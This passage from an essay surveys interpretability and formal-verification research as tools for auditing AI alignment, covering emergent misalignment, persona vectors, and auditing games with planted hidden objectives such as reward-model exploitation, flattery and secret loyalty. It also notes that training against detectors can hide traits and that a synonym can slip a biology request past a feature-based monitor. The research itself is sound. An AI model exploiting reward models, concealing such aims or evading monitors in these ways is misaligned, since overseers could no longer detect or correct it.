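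*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the search can use any reversible map, rather than only a rotation, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm perfectly. Roughly, if a layer still holds enough information to identify the input, a flexible map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's variables even if the network doesn't, and translate any change to them back into activations that give the required answer. Sutter and colleagues reached 100% accuracy in matching language models with random weights to an algorithm that works out who receives something in a sentence, although those models cannot do this task.

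A search limited to rotations can't establish that a variable is absent, because it may miss one that the network stores in a more complicated way. An unlimited search can't either, because it will find every variable in every network. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. However, they found that the map needed for a perfect match became simpler during training, so its complexity may indicate something about what a network has learned.

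Some researchers still expect one right explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the model from one whose steps also match the model's activations at each layer. They argue that an ideal explanation of the second kind is unique. Requiring the second kind would exclude many of the XOR circuits, which had to match only the network's outputs. Several explanations could still remain, because Méloux and colleagues also found 159 ways to match just two candidate algorithms to the XOR network's internal states, all with perfect interchange accuracy. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states, including the ones it leaves out. This criterion would be much better, but it brings back the problem of completeness.

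### Labels for random networks

A label for a feature can be convincing even when the network has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with SAEs trained on copies of the same models with random weights. Another model labeled 100 features from each SAE, then used the labels to judge which tokens activated those features. In many settings, especially with larger models, the labels for the random copies worked about as well as those for the trained models.

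The labels for the random copies could still be accurate, because text is full of patterns and a random network preserves some of them. Many of the random network's SAE items respond to a single word, which is easy to describe. In the trained models, items in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The usual scores didn't capture this difference. A high score therefore shows that a label predicts when an item is active, but not that the model learned the concept or uses it.

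*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares such results to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis appeared to show brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper reproduces the effect with a randomized copy of the language model BERT, in which some directions appeared to track whether a film review was positive. It recommends running every analysis on a randomized network too, and counting only what the trained network adds. This takes little extra work and removes some false discoveries, but it gives less protection against missing something that is there, which is the risk for an inspector who wants to show absence.

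Causal tests can also miss a wrong label. In a second task from Geiger and colleagues, a language model had to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word, such as "dog" and "mammal". They found a part of the activations that behaved exactly like a variable for "the first word implies the second", again with 100% accuracy. A closer look showed that it held the identities of the two words and no separate record of how they were related. Deleting a component can create the opposite error, making it seem unused when the model was using it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that networks often have several pathways that are each sufficient for a behaviour, so removing one may change nothing.

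### When a partial inventory is enough

Defenders of these tools can reply that a partial inventory still narrows the search. It is often enough to find a problem. If an SAE item leads an auditor to a hidden behaviour, the auditor can confirm it by running the model, whether or not another dictionary would have fitted equally well. Méloux and colleagues make a similar point in discussing a pragmatic view, on which explanations need only be good for prediction and control.

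A search of the inventory that finds nothing can lower the estimated probability of a problem, as a clean result from a detector does. Here too, researchers have to measure the detection rate on models with planted problems, because reconstruction error doesn't show how often the inventory would miss a hidden aim. The detection rate would fall if developers used the inventory to train the model, for the reason Yudkowsky gave about training against detectors.

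A search that finds no sign of misalignment is stronger evidence against some kinds of misalignment than others. An aim that shaped most of a model's decisions would probably involve features that are often active and have large effects, the kind current tools capture best. Finding nothing is therefore fairly good evidence against such an aim, but poor evidence against a behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger.

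Developers could also run only the parts of the network that are in the inventory. The inventory wouldn't need to be complete, because anything the tools had missed would be switched off. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, this would lose the benefit of about 90% of the training compute. Someone would also have to check the separate network that chooses which parts to switch on, since a hidden behaviour could depend on that choice.

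Finally, how much risk of a hidden aim is acceptable depends on whether developers could correct a failure. A small risk may be acceptable in a coding assistant whose mistakes people can notice and undo. MIRI's essay is about systems capable of killing everyone, where developers could not learn from the first serious failure.

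## What can be proved about a network, and what does proof cost?

Formal verification is the field that tries to prove properties of neural networks instead of only searching for violations. A verifier is a program that takes a network *f*, a set of inputs *X* and a set of acceptable outputs *Y*, and tries to prove that

$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

The set *X* usually contains infinitely many inputs, such as every image whose pixels each differ only slightly from those of a given photograph. The verifier may find a proof, find an input that breaks the property, or run out of time. It can only check a property that someone has written down exactly, and nobody can yet do that for alignment. The computation needed to prove simple properties gives a rough idea of how much a harder one would require.

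### Two neurons that share an input

Many verifiers use bound propagation, which starts with a range for each input and works out a range for each neuron, layer by layer. For example, a network might have one input *x* between −1 and 1, two neurons ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*), and an output that adds them. Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2.

That bound is correct but loose. Only one of the neurons can be active at a time, so the output is |*x*|, which never exceeds 1. The calculation overestimates the maximum because it lets *x* be 1 for the first neuron and −1 for the second. If the safety limit were 1.5, the network would be safe, but this method could not prove it.

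A better verifier keeps track of the shared input. For *x* between −1 and 1, each neuron lies between two parallel lines:

$$\tfrac{x}{2} \le \text{ReLU}(x) \le \tfrac{x}{2} + \tfrac12, \qquad -\tfrac{x}{2} \le \text{ReLU}(-x) \le -\tfrac{x}{2} + \tfrac12$$

When we add these, the *x* terms cancel and the output lies between 0 and 1, which is its exact range. Bounds on larger networks are rarely exact, because every neuron that might be on or off adds slack, and the slack builds up. To remove the slack, the verifier can split the problem into cases. In this example, if it treats positive and negative *x* separately, both neurons become linear in each case and the bounds are exact. But *n* neurons can require up to $2^n$ cases.

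### Why no method is fast on every network

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that someone given an input that violates a property can confirm the violation quickly, but no known algorithm quickly finds such an input in every network that has one. An algorithm that did could also quickly solve many other problems that computer scientists believe are hard.

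The original proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired. Their repair uses two neurons much like the pair above:

$$\text{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12 = |x - \tfrac12| - \tfrac12$$

For *x* from 0 to 1, this is zero only when *x* is 0 or 1, so requiring it to be zero forces a continuous input to act as a true-or-false value. Other neurons compute AND, OR and NOT, so deciding whether the network can reach a certain output means deciding whether a logical formula can be true, which is the standard NP-complete problem. The result holds even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that it also holds if every neuron is a ReLU.

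Sälzer and Lange also traced the difficulty to choosing which ReLU neurons are on and which are off. Once that choice is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

### What verifiers handle now

Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 prototype networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons, which gives up to $2^{300}$ (about $10^{90}$) cases, but in practice the method could ignore most of the neurons or settle them without splitting. It proved, for instance, that one of the networks always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. These networks have only five inputs, which describe the positions and courses of the aircraft, so engineers can state a dangerous situation as a range of input values, but no such range picks out the dangerous requests to a chatbot.

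*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the networks that researchers now set as tests. The largest is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The language models that Cammarata has in mind have trillions of parameters, which makes them thousands of times larger. Some of the VGG-16 tasks are also easier than the network's size suggests, because they let only one pixel change. The competition's two vision transformers have about 70,000 parameters each and two or three layers, and the task is to prove that changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 does not change the classification. One language benchmark tests a classifier with 128 hidden neurons that reads numerical summaries of sentences. The proof does not cover the language model that produces those summaries.

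Even a finished proof usually applies to an idealized network that computes with exact numbers, whereas real computers round them. Ladner and colleagues changed the competition's rules because two tools could give contradictory answers about a borderline case and both be marked correct.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Most of these proofs concern a small region around one input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a model would reduce the computation needed to guarantee its accuracy over all inputs. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one attention head and no MLP layer, and the models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

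The researchers found that the models do this with an attention head that gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and then copies what it attends to. Near-ties are difficult. Given 50, 49, 49 and 49, the head puts only about 53% of its attention on the 50.

They then wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. Each computes a minimum accuracy from the weights. Four of them show the pattern:

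| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Check pairs, keeping track of shared values | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Check pairs without doing so | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The first proof treats the model as a black box and runs it on all 16.8 million inputs. The second uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. For the input 10, 30, 50, 20, if the model is correct when the 10 and the 30 are both replaced by the same number, whether that number is 10, 30, 50 or 20, it must also be correct on the original. The second proof therefore only has to check combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other, which takes about four million times less work.

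To reduce the computation further, the researchers had to avoid considering three numbers at once. They needed the minimum of a sum such as *f*(*x*, *y*) + *g*(*y*, *z*). Minimizing the two terms separately lets *y* take different values in each, which is the mistake from the two-neuron example. But *g* hardly depended on *z*, so they moved its average over *z* into the first term, where it uses the same *y* as *f*, and bounded the small remainder separately. This raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

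The last column counts the free parameters still needed to describe the model's behaviour if the structure the proof assumes is right. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer. The guarantee also depended on how well the explanation fit the model. Some proofs approximate the attention scores by a single pattern, and these gave higher guarantees for the same length of proof when the model followed that pattern more closely.

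This makes compact proofs a useful test of explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes this use and names follow-up work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. Heap and colleagues found that labels for a random network can score as well as labels for a trained one. In a compact proof, a wrong explanation can only produce a low guarantee, never a false one, because each proof strategy gives a valid minimum whatever the weights are.

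The result is less encouraging as a route to safety. The task is trivial and the model gets nearly all inputs right, but the best of the proofs that need the least computation still leaves about 30% of inputs unaccounted for.

### Small errors without structure

Gross and colleagues think the main obstacle is error that follows no pattern they can describe. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Approximating the product by one pattern gave a small error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy guarantee became worthless.

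Superposition probably makes this problem common. In the earlier example of 100 active features in 10,000 dimensions, the overlaps mostly cancel and leave a typical error of about 0.1. Someone who can't prove that they cancel has to assume that all 100 overlaps, of about 0.01 each, could add up to an error of 1. That is as large as if the absent feature were fully present, and the next layer's bounds have to allow for it. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. If they are right, distributed representations make proofs require a lot of computation even when someone has correctly identified every feature.

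### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded this work on compact proofs, has proposed giving up proof in favour of reasoned estimates. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the idea in 2022 in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. Their default is to treat two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection:

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

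A heuristic argument is a list of the connections found so far, and each new connection revises the estimate. In the two-neuron network, suppose *x* is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Each neuron then averages 1/4, so the default estimate for the average of their product is 1/16. Noticing that the neurons read the same input with opposite signs lowers the estimate to 0, which is correct. For the 100 overlaps, the default estimate gives the realistic error of 0.1, whereas a proof would have to allow an error of 1. Gross and colleagues suggest that moving to guarantees of this kind might overcome their obstacle.

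The estimate is attractive for alignment because it comes from the network's structure and not from samples, so it could cover events too rare to show up in testing. If a disastrous output needs three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in 10,000, the estimate is one in a trillion, which is too low for any feasible number of tests to detect.

In the same example, the true probability could be one in 10,000 if all three conditions have a common cause, such as a particular password in the prompt. An unnoticed connection weakens the guarantee of a compact proof, but it can make a heuristic estimate wrong by any amount, without warning. Heuristic arguments therefore still rely on finding the connections that matter, which is the problem of completeness again.

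### Proofs about the tools

Verifiers can't yet handle a whole language model, but they can check some of the tools that people use to interpret one. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) applied verification to circuits in image models. They connected a network and a proposed circuit to the same input and used a verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs over a whole region of inputs. Circuits that earlier methods found by testing samples could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the input.

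Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, did something similar for sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which they call interpretable replacement networks. They first reworded sentences and checked whether the 20 most active features stayed the same. Their measure is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, so two lists that share 11 of their 20 features score 11/29, or 0.38. The averages over layers were:

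| Model | Autoencoder, one synonym | Autoencoder, full rewrite | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | – | – |

The instability is real, but the paper emphasizes the most dramatic cases. The drops of 73% and 95% are for the worst layer of the GPT-2 autoencoder, the least stable in the table. In the opening example, a synonym removes the biological features from a request about growing a laboratory culture, so a monitor would let the request through. According to the appendix, the researchers found this by searching the space between the activations of real paraphrases, and the point they found need not correspond to any sentence.

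Rewording a sentence may also change what the model itself does. In GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym changed the predicted next token 21% of the time. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured how far the replacement can stray from the part of the model it imitates. For a transcoder, they look for the smallest δ such that

$$\|\text{MLP}(h) - \text{transcoder}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in H$$

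where *H* is a region of activations around a sentence and its paraphrases, and the double bars stand for the largest difference in any coordinate. An adversarial search finds a difference that really occurs, so δ can't be smaller than that. A verifier proves a limit that no difference in the region exceeds. In GPT-2 both numbers grew in later layers, which means that the replacements really do get worse there and the verifier isn't just being cautious. Retraining one autoencoder with the verifier in the loop cut the proven limit by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to stay on the list.

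This guarantee covers one layer at a time. *H* comes from sampled paraphrases, and carrying a set of inputs through all the earlier layers gives bounds too loose to be useful. Ladner and Althoff hope to chain the layers together, but at layer 6 of GPT-2 their regions were about five times too small for that. They also acknowledge that a faithful replacement may have no feature for something unsafe.

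### The cost of finding a circuit

Someone has to find a circuit before a verifier can check it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find circuits in networks made of MLP layers. Deciding whether some circuit of a given size reproduces the network's output on a single input is NP-complete. Requiring the circuit to work on every input makes the problem harder still, because checking even one candidate then means considering all inputs. The search remains hard in shallow networks, and finding a circuit close to the smallest possible size is also hard.

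Some searches take little computation, such as finding all the neurons that activate on every example of a concept and on none of a set of counterexamples. This fits recent research, in which researchers have labelled neurons much faster than they have explained what the neurons do together.

It is also easy to find a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. If we switch on a network's neurons one at a time, in any order, the behaviour is absent at the start and present by the end, so at some point adding one neuron must make the difference. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point among a million neurons in about 20 tests. The neurons switched on by that point form the circuit, but any number of the others in it may be useless, and it may fail on inputs that nobody tried. Adolfi and colleagues think that common methods for finding circuits often return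 something like this, which would explain why the circuits pass their first tests and then disappoint.

Removing neurons one at a time doesn't guarantee a minimal circuit either. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, a circuit has one part that carries the answer and two identical parts that cancel each other. Removing any single part breaks the circuit, but removing both identical parts leaves it working.

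### The worst case and the trained case

These hardness results show that no efficient method works on every network, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that NP-complete problems have no fast general solution. A particular trained network may still be easy, because the proofs use networks built to encode logical puzzles, and training may never produce similar ones. The collision-avoidance networks were far easier than $2^{300}$ cases would suggest. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes the problem easier, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. The worst case matters more when someone hides a defect on purpose, because theorists have shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some such defects can escape every efficient test.

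How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it computes its function. One of the competition's benchmarks comes from a program called ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but is harder to verify. It replaces neurons that are always on or always off over the region in question with ones that can switch, so the verifier has to consider more cases. Training can have the opposite effect, as it did for Ladner and Althoff's autoencoder. Several of the competition's other networks were also trained in ways meant to make them easier to verify, and a developer who wants a proof can plan for it before training the network.

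## Is a model's goal stored in any particular place?

Nobody can yet prove much about a whole language model, but if one component held the model's goals, someone checking its alignment could examine that component and largely ignore the rest. Philosophers were already arguing in 1990 about whether a neural network could have such components.

### Sixteen propositions in 73 numbers

Ramsey, Stich and Garon's *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) is mainly about beliefs, but they thought their argument also covered desires. The argument has three premises.

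The first is about everyday psychology, the practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. It treats each belief as a separate state with a meaning, which can cause some actions and play no part in others. They called this propositional modularity. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice may want to go to her office both to send some email and to talk to her assistant. We assume there is a fact about which reason made her go, even if either would have been enough.

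An auditor similarly wants to know what a model is aiming for when it gives a helpful answer. The model might aim to help or to pass a test, and the answer could be identical either way.

The second premise is that some networks have no separate states of this kind. Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with 16 inputs, 4 hidden units and 1 output to classify 16 propositions as true or false, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It also correctly classified "Cats have legs", which was not in its training data. The network has only 73 adjustable numbers (68 weights and 5 biases), and many of them contribute to every answer. A second network, trained on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs", differed from the first in many places, and no part of the difference corresponded to the new proposition. Ramsey and colleagues argued that it makes no sense to ask whether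 the representation of one proposition in this kind of network caused a particular answer.

The comparison between the two networks is weaker than it looks because networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even if they learn the same things.

The third premise concerns when a new theory shows that the things in an old one don't exist. Astronomers still believed in planets after Copernicus, but chemists dropped phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, because nothing in the new chemistry resembled it closely enough. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like the small network, beliefs don't exist either. They did not argue that human memory does work this way, and they admitted that how much resemblance is enough is a judgment call.

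### Where the beliefs might be

Some philosophers reject the first premise because they think everyday psychology implies nothing about how a mind is built, so no discovery about the mind's structure could refute it. William Lycan similarly argued that we could give up large parts of our ordinary theory of belief and still be talking about beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues replied that by this standard phlogiston also exists and is really oxygen.

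The replies that matter more for alignment accept the first premise but look for separate beliefs somewhere other than individual weights. A word processor may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, but someone who knew the addresses could still erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding a hidden code like this in a network would seriously undermine their argument. Researchers have since found partial examples. Saha and colleagues, for instance, separated functions that shared the same neurons.

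Other critics proposed that a belief is a pattern of activation. When the small network processes "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each proposition has its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last for years, whereas a pattern exists only while the network processes the input, and that a network has only one pattern at a time. The first objection is good, but the second is weak for current models because one activation vector can be the sum of many features.

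The critics then proposed that a lasting belief is a disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues objected that all these dispositions come from the same weights, so nobody could say that one was active on some occasion while another was idle. Researchers can now often test this in a large model by removing one direction from the activations and checking whether the answer changes. So the 1990 argument is not a good reason to think that models have no separate goals, and researchers have to find out by experiment whether a given goal is separate.

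Some goals are stored in an obvious place. A language agent is a program built around a language model that writes down its plans and goals as text. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that these agents have beliefs and desires in the sense of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that thoughts are sentences in an inner language. Here the language is English, so anyone can read it. But whether the model acts on the text, and whether it also pursues something else, depends on its weights.

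### Dispositions with no representation

A goal might also be real without the model representing it anywhere. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates two claims that interpretability researchers often treat as one. The weak claim is that many of the features a network uses are directions in its activation space. The strong claim is that all or nearly all of them are. If the strong claim is true and each direction has a single meaning that people can understand, a long enough list of features would describe the model completely, and developers could check the list for anything dangerous. Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, accepts the weak claim but doubts the strong one.

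The main argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess player could decide how to move a knight by consulting an internal statement of the rule, but would then have to apply it. If applying it took another internal statement, the process would never end, so at some point a system must do the right thing without looking anything up. Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. His best-known example is a chess program that tends to bring out its queen early. An opponent can predict and exploit this tendency, although no line of the program's code specifies it.

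Smith also discusses AlphaZero, a chess program that may choose a move because it did well in a deep search of possible continuations. The program contains the decision, but perhaps no statement of the reasons for it. This is weaker evidence about language models, since AlphaZero's search is a separate procedure and Smith would be surprised to find a literal version of it in a language model's weights. Bacteria are a better comparison. Their many behaviours together spread their genes, but they don't represent that goal at all.

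A language model could be misaligned without storing a goal in any particular place. For example, a chatbot might learn to agree with users' opinions, soften criticism and leave out unwelcome facts. It would act as though it wanted approval, but an inspector might find only a collection of habits, each with a harmless label. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) holds that having beliefs and desires takes both internal representations and dispositions to act, so on that view the chatbot may not want approval at all, even though it would still mislead its users.

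Tacit dispositions still have causes. The chatbot's habits come from particular weights, which a full account of the model would include. But the inspector would still have to work out what the habits produce together. Smith therefore thinks that looking for explicit representations is a reasonable way to find examples of worrying behaviour, but a poor way to guarantee that there is none.

### A vector for a character trait

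How many traits are tacit is an empirical question, and some that matter for alignment have turned out to be surprisingly compact. The simplest evidence comes from persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as malice, and then prompt it not to. They average the residual stream over each set of answers and subtract:

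$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}$$

Adding *v* to the stream as a steering vector should strengthen the trait, and subtracting *v* should weaken it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies the method to 53 traits.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues could use trait vectors to steer a model's traits in both directions and to predict how fine-tuning would change its character. Chen and colleagues also reported that the vectors' success at monitoring came mostly from distinguishing types of prompt, and that the vectors were less successful after controlling for prompt type. Negative traits also tended to change together, so the vector for one may not be specific to that trait.

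### From insecure code to general malice

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Because the narrow training changes behaviour on so many topics, emergent misalignment is a good case in which to look for a compact cause inside the model.

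Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a place in GPT-4o (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most, steered the model with each, and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made such answers less common. The change in this one feature separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. The feature's activity also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still passed the behavioural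 test.

But the other features had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature led the model to recommend more crimes but not to make more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that subtracting the toxic persona feature almost completely suppressed misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, but not in one trained on bad legal advice.

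### Do different fine-tunes share a direction?

Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of one model on different kinds of harmful advice and extracted a misalignment direction from each. Nadaf reports that these directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). Removing one model's direction at every layer cut that model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two other fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

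Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether such models also share components. They took three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ranked 368 attention heads in each by how far they moved the original model towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tunes. The researchers then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model:

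| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports tips | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Five heads are a very small part of a model, and the effect was much larger than for random heads from the same layers. But between a fifth and three fifths of the misalignment remained. The test also used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

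These studies mostly compared fine-tunes on similar data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tunes on data in different formats. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the direction from medical advice had a similarity of 0.77 with the direction from financial advice, but −0.04 with the direction from insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, whereas removing only the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%.

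The low similarity might partly reflect format, since a difference between averages includes everything that differs between the two sets of answers. The rise to 15.28% is harder to explain this way. Li and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned models were most malicious on prompts whose activations in the original model were close to those of the training data. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Emergent misalignment therefore depends on what the model was trained on, and no single direction found so far accounts for all of it.

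### A handle is not the only cause

Steering along a direction may let researchers turn a trait up and down, but it can't establish that the trait comes from that direction. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever *p* + *q* is greater than 1, where *p* is its activity along a persona direction and *q* is everything else that contributes to misbehavior. Both start at 0, and fine-tuning raises *q* to 2 without affecting *p*. Adding 2 to *p* makes the original model misbehave, and subtracting 2 from *p* makes the fine-tuned model behave. Both steering tests succeed, even though the persona direction played no part in what fine-tuning did.

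OpenAI's toxic persona feature became more active after fine-tuning, so it is probably part of the cause. But changing other features or directions can also reduce the same kind of misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) examined the features whose activity had fallen most. Restoring one of them, which seems to represent the model's usual role as an assistant, brought misalignment below 1% in every model tested. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama-3.3-70B model that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice. Steering it with an honesty direction from the original model also lowered that rate.

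Removing a direction is a better test of cause than steering, because removal would have changed nothing in the example above. Nadaf ran this test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the model the same text twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one. The differences in the model's activations defined a small persona subspace. Blocking this subspace throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. But the block also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so it may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all.

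When Nadaf removed the subspace from the model's activations only after the model had become misaligned, misalignment fell by just 36%. The remaining misalignment may depend on other directions, or removal may be less effective at this stage. Nadaf intervened at three layers, whereas Soligo and colleagues got their best result by intervening at every layer.

Three attempts to edit the disposition out of the weights also failed. In one, only 0.3% of the fine-tuning update lay along the persona subspace, and deleting that part made little difference. All three edits mapped the subspace to weights in the same way, so a different mapping might work. Still, the results so far fit the critics of the 1990 argument quite well, because the trait is fairly compact as a pattern of activation but nobody has found a compact place for it in the weights.

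Training can also lead a model to represent a trait along directions other than the one researchers identified. Nadaf reports that this happened when Chen and colleagues penalized a model during training for changing along a trait's direction. Yudkowsky had warned that training a model against a detector could have this effect.

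## What have audits with interpretability tools established?

Researchers who cause emergent misalignment in a model know what is wrong with it, so they can use that model to test tools for finding hidden problems. Auditing games build on this idea by having one group train a model to have a hidden problem and a second group try to find it without knowing what it is. The trainers can then check the auditors' answers, which nobody can do for an ordinary model.

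### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known auditing game. Their model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these biases. It also exploited others that this training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just the specific behaviors it was trained on.

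Four teams looked for the problem. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, where much of this work took place, described the exercise as practical experience in using interpretability to find flaws.

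The game shows that outsiders with enough access can find a hidden objective, but not how much the model's internals helped, because the losing team lacked the training data as well as the weights. Searching the data was also unusually likely to work here, since the invented documents described the biases in plain English. If a model developed a bad aim by itself, there might be no such documents.

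One model is also a very small sample. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. The models don't reveal these behaviours when asked directly. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools so that the tools can be compared.

The agent did best with tools that need only prompts and answers, especially ones in which another model writes varied prompts for the audited model. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but less. Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them alone, yet did not improve the agent's success, perhaps because an investigator also has to notice the important clue among many irrelevant ones. Models were easier to audit when the researchers had planted the behaviour by training them on invented documents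 than when they had trained them on examples of the behaviour.

### Turning activations into sentences

A newer tool did better in a similar test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy describes an activation vector in ordinary text, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. A sparse autoencoder also rebuilds the vector, but from a list of dictionary items that need separate labelling, whereas this tool gives the auditor sentences that don't.

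On a benchmark in which agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, agents with this tool outperformed the baselines. They could succeed even without the model's training data. This is better evidence than the four-team game that examining a model's internals is useful, because the agents could not have found the answer in that data.

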